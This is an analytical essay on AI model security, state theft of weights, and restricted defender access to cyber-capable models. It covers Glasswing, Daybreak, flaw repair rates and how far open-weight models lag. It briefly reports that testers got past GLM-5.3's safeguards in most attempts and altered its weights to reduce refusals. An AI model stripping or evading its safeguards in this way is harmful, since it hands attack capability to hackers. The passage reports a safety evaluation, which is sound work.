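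Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require evaluators with sensitive access to protect it in proportion to the possible harm. This is reasonable but would be expensive for a small non-profit. Developers could avoid most of the expense by having evaluators work on the company's premises and computers. Anthropic has promised to accept such embedded evaluators. They would depend on the company for access, though, so a contract should prevent it from using security as a pretext to remove a critic.

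Companies can also use security as a respectable reason to withhold embarrassing facts. In the February report, an appendix that Anthropic removed entirely from the public version comes just before a section on how the company protects its weights. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the exact defences would help an attacker. Anthropic has proposed that an independent evaluator read the full text and publish a view on whether each removal was justified, which would be a much better check than the company's word.

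### Which measures a state threat explains

The threat of state attacks is the best explanation for Google's redesign after 2009 and for Anthropic's interest in SL4. It is probably part of the reason for the office sweeps and the hires from intelligence agencies. It doesn't explain the May 2025 protections well, because Anthropic left targeted state attacks out of the standard, and it hardly explains the pauses of August 2026. OpenAI's compartments and Meta's closed building would make sense for any company with valuable secrets and determined competitors.

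The delayed training run could belong to either group. The papers that Anthropic's executives read before approving the delay would probably show which, since they normally describe the threat and the consequences of doing nothing. Job descriptions and the dates when the companies approved the posts would help classify the hires. If OpenAI decided to recruit from the CIA before it found the recorder in September 2026, the discovery did not prompt that decision.

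A security budget divided by purpose would be even more useful evidence of a developer's motives than any single decision, because foreign intelligence services and commercial rivals want only some of the same things. Next year's prices and release dates are useful mainly to rivals, and a defence ministry's conversations with Claude mainly to foreign governments. If a developer spends far more on guarding those conversations than its customers demand, it is probably worried about states. An auditor could examine the figures in confidence and publish only the proportions, so that the public would learn a good deal without attackers learning where the defences are weak.

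## Whether guarding or withholding a model gives defenders time

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that did almost as well as Mythos Preview on one test of writing attack code. If a rival can catch up in about five months, neither guarding nor withholding a model will keep its abilities from attackers for long. Either may still be worthwhile if defenders use those months to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found.

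Guarding the weights stops thieves from running the model without supervision. Withholding the model also stops paying customers from using it, some of whom may be hackers using false names.

### Who may use the restricted models

The first partners in Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, build or maintain software that many other organisations rely on, so one repair can protect people outside the programme. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They were in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

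OpenAI's Daybreak programme has several levels of access. *Daybreak* (22 June 2026), the company's announcement, recommends GPT-5.5 with "Trusted Access" for most defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses fewer requests and is monitored more closely, and is for verified defenders whose authorised work requires it. Security companies can also build GPT-5.5 into their products, so their customers benefit without using the model directly.

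Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had given verified access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by May. This helps more defenders than Glasswing does, but it also gives a hacker with a false identity more chances to get in.

### What defenders found and repaired

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical) in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

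Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 repairs among 1,596 findings of all severities that Anthropic had reported. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports so that they had time to design patches. By 22 May security specialists had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as serious, and about 91 per cent were real. Anthropic reported another 1,129 findings without this check at maintainers' request.

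OpenAI tried to ease this problem with Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak. In it, security researchers check the findings, then write and test patches for the maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* web page listed its results by November.

| Work | Date | Flaws or issues | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan, serious flaws only | May 2026 | 530 reported | 75 |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, all severities | May 2026 | 1,596 reported | 97 |
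| Patch the Planet | By November 2026 | 1,885 identified | 661 patches written, 458 accepted |

Maintainers of the projects in OpenAI's Patch the Planet had accepted patches equal to about 24 per cent of the issues, compared with 6 per cent for Anthropic's scan in May. This suggests that sending people along with the model helps. However, the comparison isn't like for like, because OpenAI's projects had agreed to take part and its count comes from several months later.

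The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws Anthropic found had been repaired and that the company was asking for trust without releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic answered that most reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually give software makers before publishing a flaw, and that publishing details earlier would put users at risk.

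Ninety days was not enough time for maintainers to repair the open-source flaws that Anthropic was tracking. In November it could confirm only 629 repairs, about 12 per cent of the total. If that count is comparable with the one in May, maintainers had repaired about 90 flaws a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

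Anthropic's average of two weeks per patch is misleading if it covers only the patches that maintainers had finished by May, because it would leave out slower repairs that were still unfinished.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download the best open-weight model, so it sets a minimum for what attackers can do. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that such models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall.

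Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking specifically, down from six to ten months in 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated attack with many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

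The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older (CAISI, 2026). Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

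The lag also depends on how reliable a model has to be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the network test called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. One success in ten can be enough for an attacker with hundreds of poorly protected targets, but a spy who has one chance to break into a ministry needs a more reliable model.

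### The test of GLM-5.3

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August. The company had given it practice at finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic tested the model and published the results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better. The test also doesn't show that the two are equal at other tasks.

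GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than its hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Kumari reports that the team also modified the weights so that the model refused less often but could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and these results support Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a strong hacking model, but not that it has caught up with the newest closed models. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before August, so CAISI's estimate fits Anthropic's result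 quite well.

The security company Irregular found a larger gap in multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, and GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, but Z.ai came close in under three. OpenAI had come close even sooner. By early May, tests put GPT-5.5 only slightly behind Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar benchmark results as a reason to doubt that Mythos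 Preview was exceptional. But OpenAI can refuse requests and close accounts, so a closed model like GPT-5.5 helps attackers much less than a comparable open-weight one.

### How long the head start lasts

If a thief steals a model on the day its training ends, only the thief and the developer have it until the developer releases it. The thief then keeps an advantage over ordinary attackers until an equally good open-weight model appears. The thief's lead over those attackers is therefore the time from the end of training to release, plus the time from release to the open-weight model. If the developer releases the model to vetted defenders after three months and a comparable open-weight model appears five months later, the lead is eight months.

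| When a state steals the model | Its lead over attackers who wait for an open-weight model | Defenders' head start over that state |
|---|---|---|
| On the day training ends | 8 months | None: the state starts 3 months before them |
| On the day defenders get access | 5 months | None |
| Two months after defenders get access | 3 months | 2 months |
| Never | None | 5 months |

Defenders can rely on their five months only if the developer also guards the weights. A developer that withholds a model but guards it badly could give a hostile state a three-month head start on defenders. A limit on outgoing data that made copying the weights take 93 days would use up three of the thief's eight months.

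Five months is about 150 days. If it takes two weeks to check and report a flaw, two weeks to write the patch, and 45 days for users to install it, which is roughly the time finders usually allow before they publish the details, the whole process takes 73 days. That leaves defenders more than two months to spare. If the maintainer needs 90 days to write the patch, the process takes 149 days, and only flaws found almost immediately would be repaired in time.

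The head start therefore helps most with browsers and cloud services, whose makers can write a patch quickly and install it for most users. It does little for old routers that nobody updates, like those Salt Typhoon broke into through known flaws.

A patch can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the Chinese model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined the two flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anyone who takes 45 days to install a patch may therefore be exposed for most of that time.

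The benefit also depends on how many flaws defenders repair. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws, and an open-weight model later finds 20 of the same ones. If maintainers have repaired a random 12 per cent of the 100 by then, attackers can still use about 18 of the 20. If maintainers have repaired 60 per cent, attackers can use about eight. At November's repair rates for open-source software, more engineers to write patches would help defenders more than another month of exclusive access.

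### Who is left out

Critics object that restricted access favours large, rich organisations and American allies. Glasswing had about 200 partners after June, but Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. The programme's preference for widely used software is a good way to choose the first 200, since a hospital in a poor country benefits when somebody repairs its operating system, but the hospital still has to find the faults in its own network without the model.

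Daybreak reaches more organisations. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, non-profits and others that might not be able to pay. But the subsidies don't determine which countries get access. By June OpenAI had arrangements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and was working with the British government, all of them close American partners.

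Allies can't rely on access either. Quartz reported in May that OpenAI had offered the EU its cyber model a month earlier, while Anthropic had not yet made a comparable offer. The American suspension of Anthropic's models in June cut off approved foreign users at once. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. A foreign bank that has lost access to an American model has a good reason to build its defences around a Chinese open-weight model, because nobody can cut off access to it.

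### How it looks from Beijing

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that his article appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen wrote that the two models marked a sharp increase in AI's ability to find flaws and develop malicious software.

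According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and described AI as an "international public good". He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, or discuss his own country's hacking.

Some of this is politics. The first of the six risks in Chen's article was to China's "political security", and praising openness helps Chinese companies that give their models away. But a Chinese official could also be sincerely worried. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on classified systems, and Beijing can't see whether an agency that finds a flaw reports it or keeps it for an attack. The developers could reduce the suspicion by requiring government partners to report every flaw they find in widely used software, though an intelligence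 agency would be unlikely to agree.

Withholding dangerous models is no longer only an American practice, which makes it harder to treat as a sign of hostile intent. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights and gave selected partners access first, and that its language echoed Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

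### Whether withholding makes theft more tempting

When a model is on general sale, a state can use it through a false account, though the developer may notice. Withholding the model removes that easy option, so the state has to steal the model, steal a partner's access or wait. This makes both kinds of theft more attractive. Partners also hold lists of unrepaired flaws, which gives states another reason to attack them.

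A short lag between a frontier model and a comparable open-weight one makes waiting more attractive to a would-be thief. If stealing the weights takes six months to prepare and a comparable open-weight model is five months away, the theft is hardly worthwhile. Lasting access to the developer's network would make theft more worthwhile, because the thief could take each new model as soon as it was ready. The states most likely to get such access would also benefit most from a few months of exclusive use.

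Restricting access to a model also means trusting many people. Each of Glasswing's roughly 200 partners has employees and suppliers whom a spy could trick or bribe, and an outside group had already gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April.

Chen's article is weak evidence that China plans to steal either model, but it shows that a senior intelligence official considers them important. A developer therefore has good reason to strengthen its security before announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell.

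### Measuring the head start

A better measure of repairs would be how long users take to install patches for half of all reported flaws, counting those still unfixed. Anthropic and its partners could publish this figure separately for browsers, cloud services, open-source projects and devices, to show where repairs can be finished within four to seven months.

Testers also need to know how many of the same flaws attackers would find. Each time a strong open-weight model appears, they could give it the software that Glasswing's partners had examined, in the versions people were using in April. They would count how many of the flaws found by the partners the model also found, and how many of those were still unpatched. The head start made a difference for the flaws that the model found but users had already patched. The testers should use flaws whose details nobody has published, since the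 model may have learned about published ones in training.

Attack statistics are harder to interpret. By mid-September reports of new flaws had reached record levels, but Martin writes that nobody had observed a matching rise in attacks. Repairs may have kept pace, or attackers may not yet have had strong enough models. In October, soon after GLM-5.3 became available, security firms reported a surge in attacks, but the timing alone doesn't show that attackers used the model.

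If more organisations qualify for a programme than it can admit, the developer could get better evidence by choosing among them at random and comparing how many in each group, admitted and not admitted, suffer serious break-ins over the next year. If access cut the rate from 20 to 10 per cent, the trial would need about 200 organisations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would understate the benefit, because repairs to shared software also protect the organisations that were not admitted.

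Developers could investigate whether withholding a model affects theft by counting serious attempts to reach each model, starting before they announce whether they will sell or withhold it. If attempts rose after the announcement for withheld models but not for comparable models on sale, that would suggest that withholding attracts thieves. Developers would have to monitor both kinds of model equally closely, or they would find more attempts on the withheld ones simply because they were monitoring them more.
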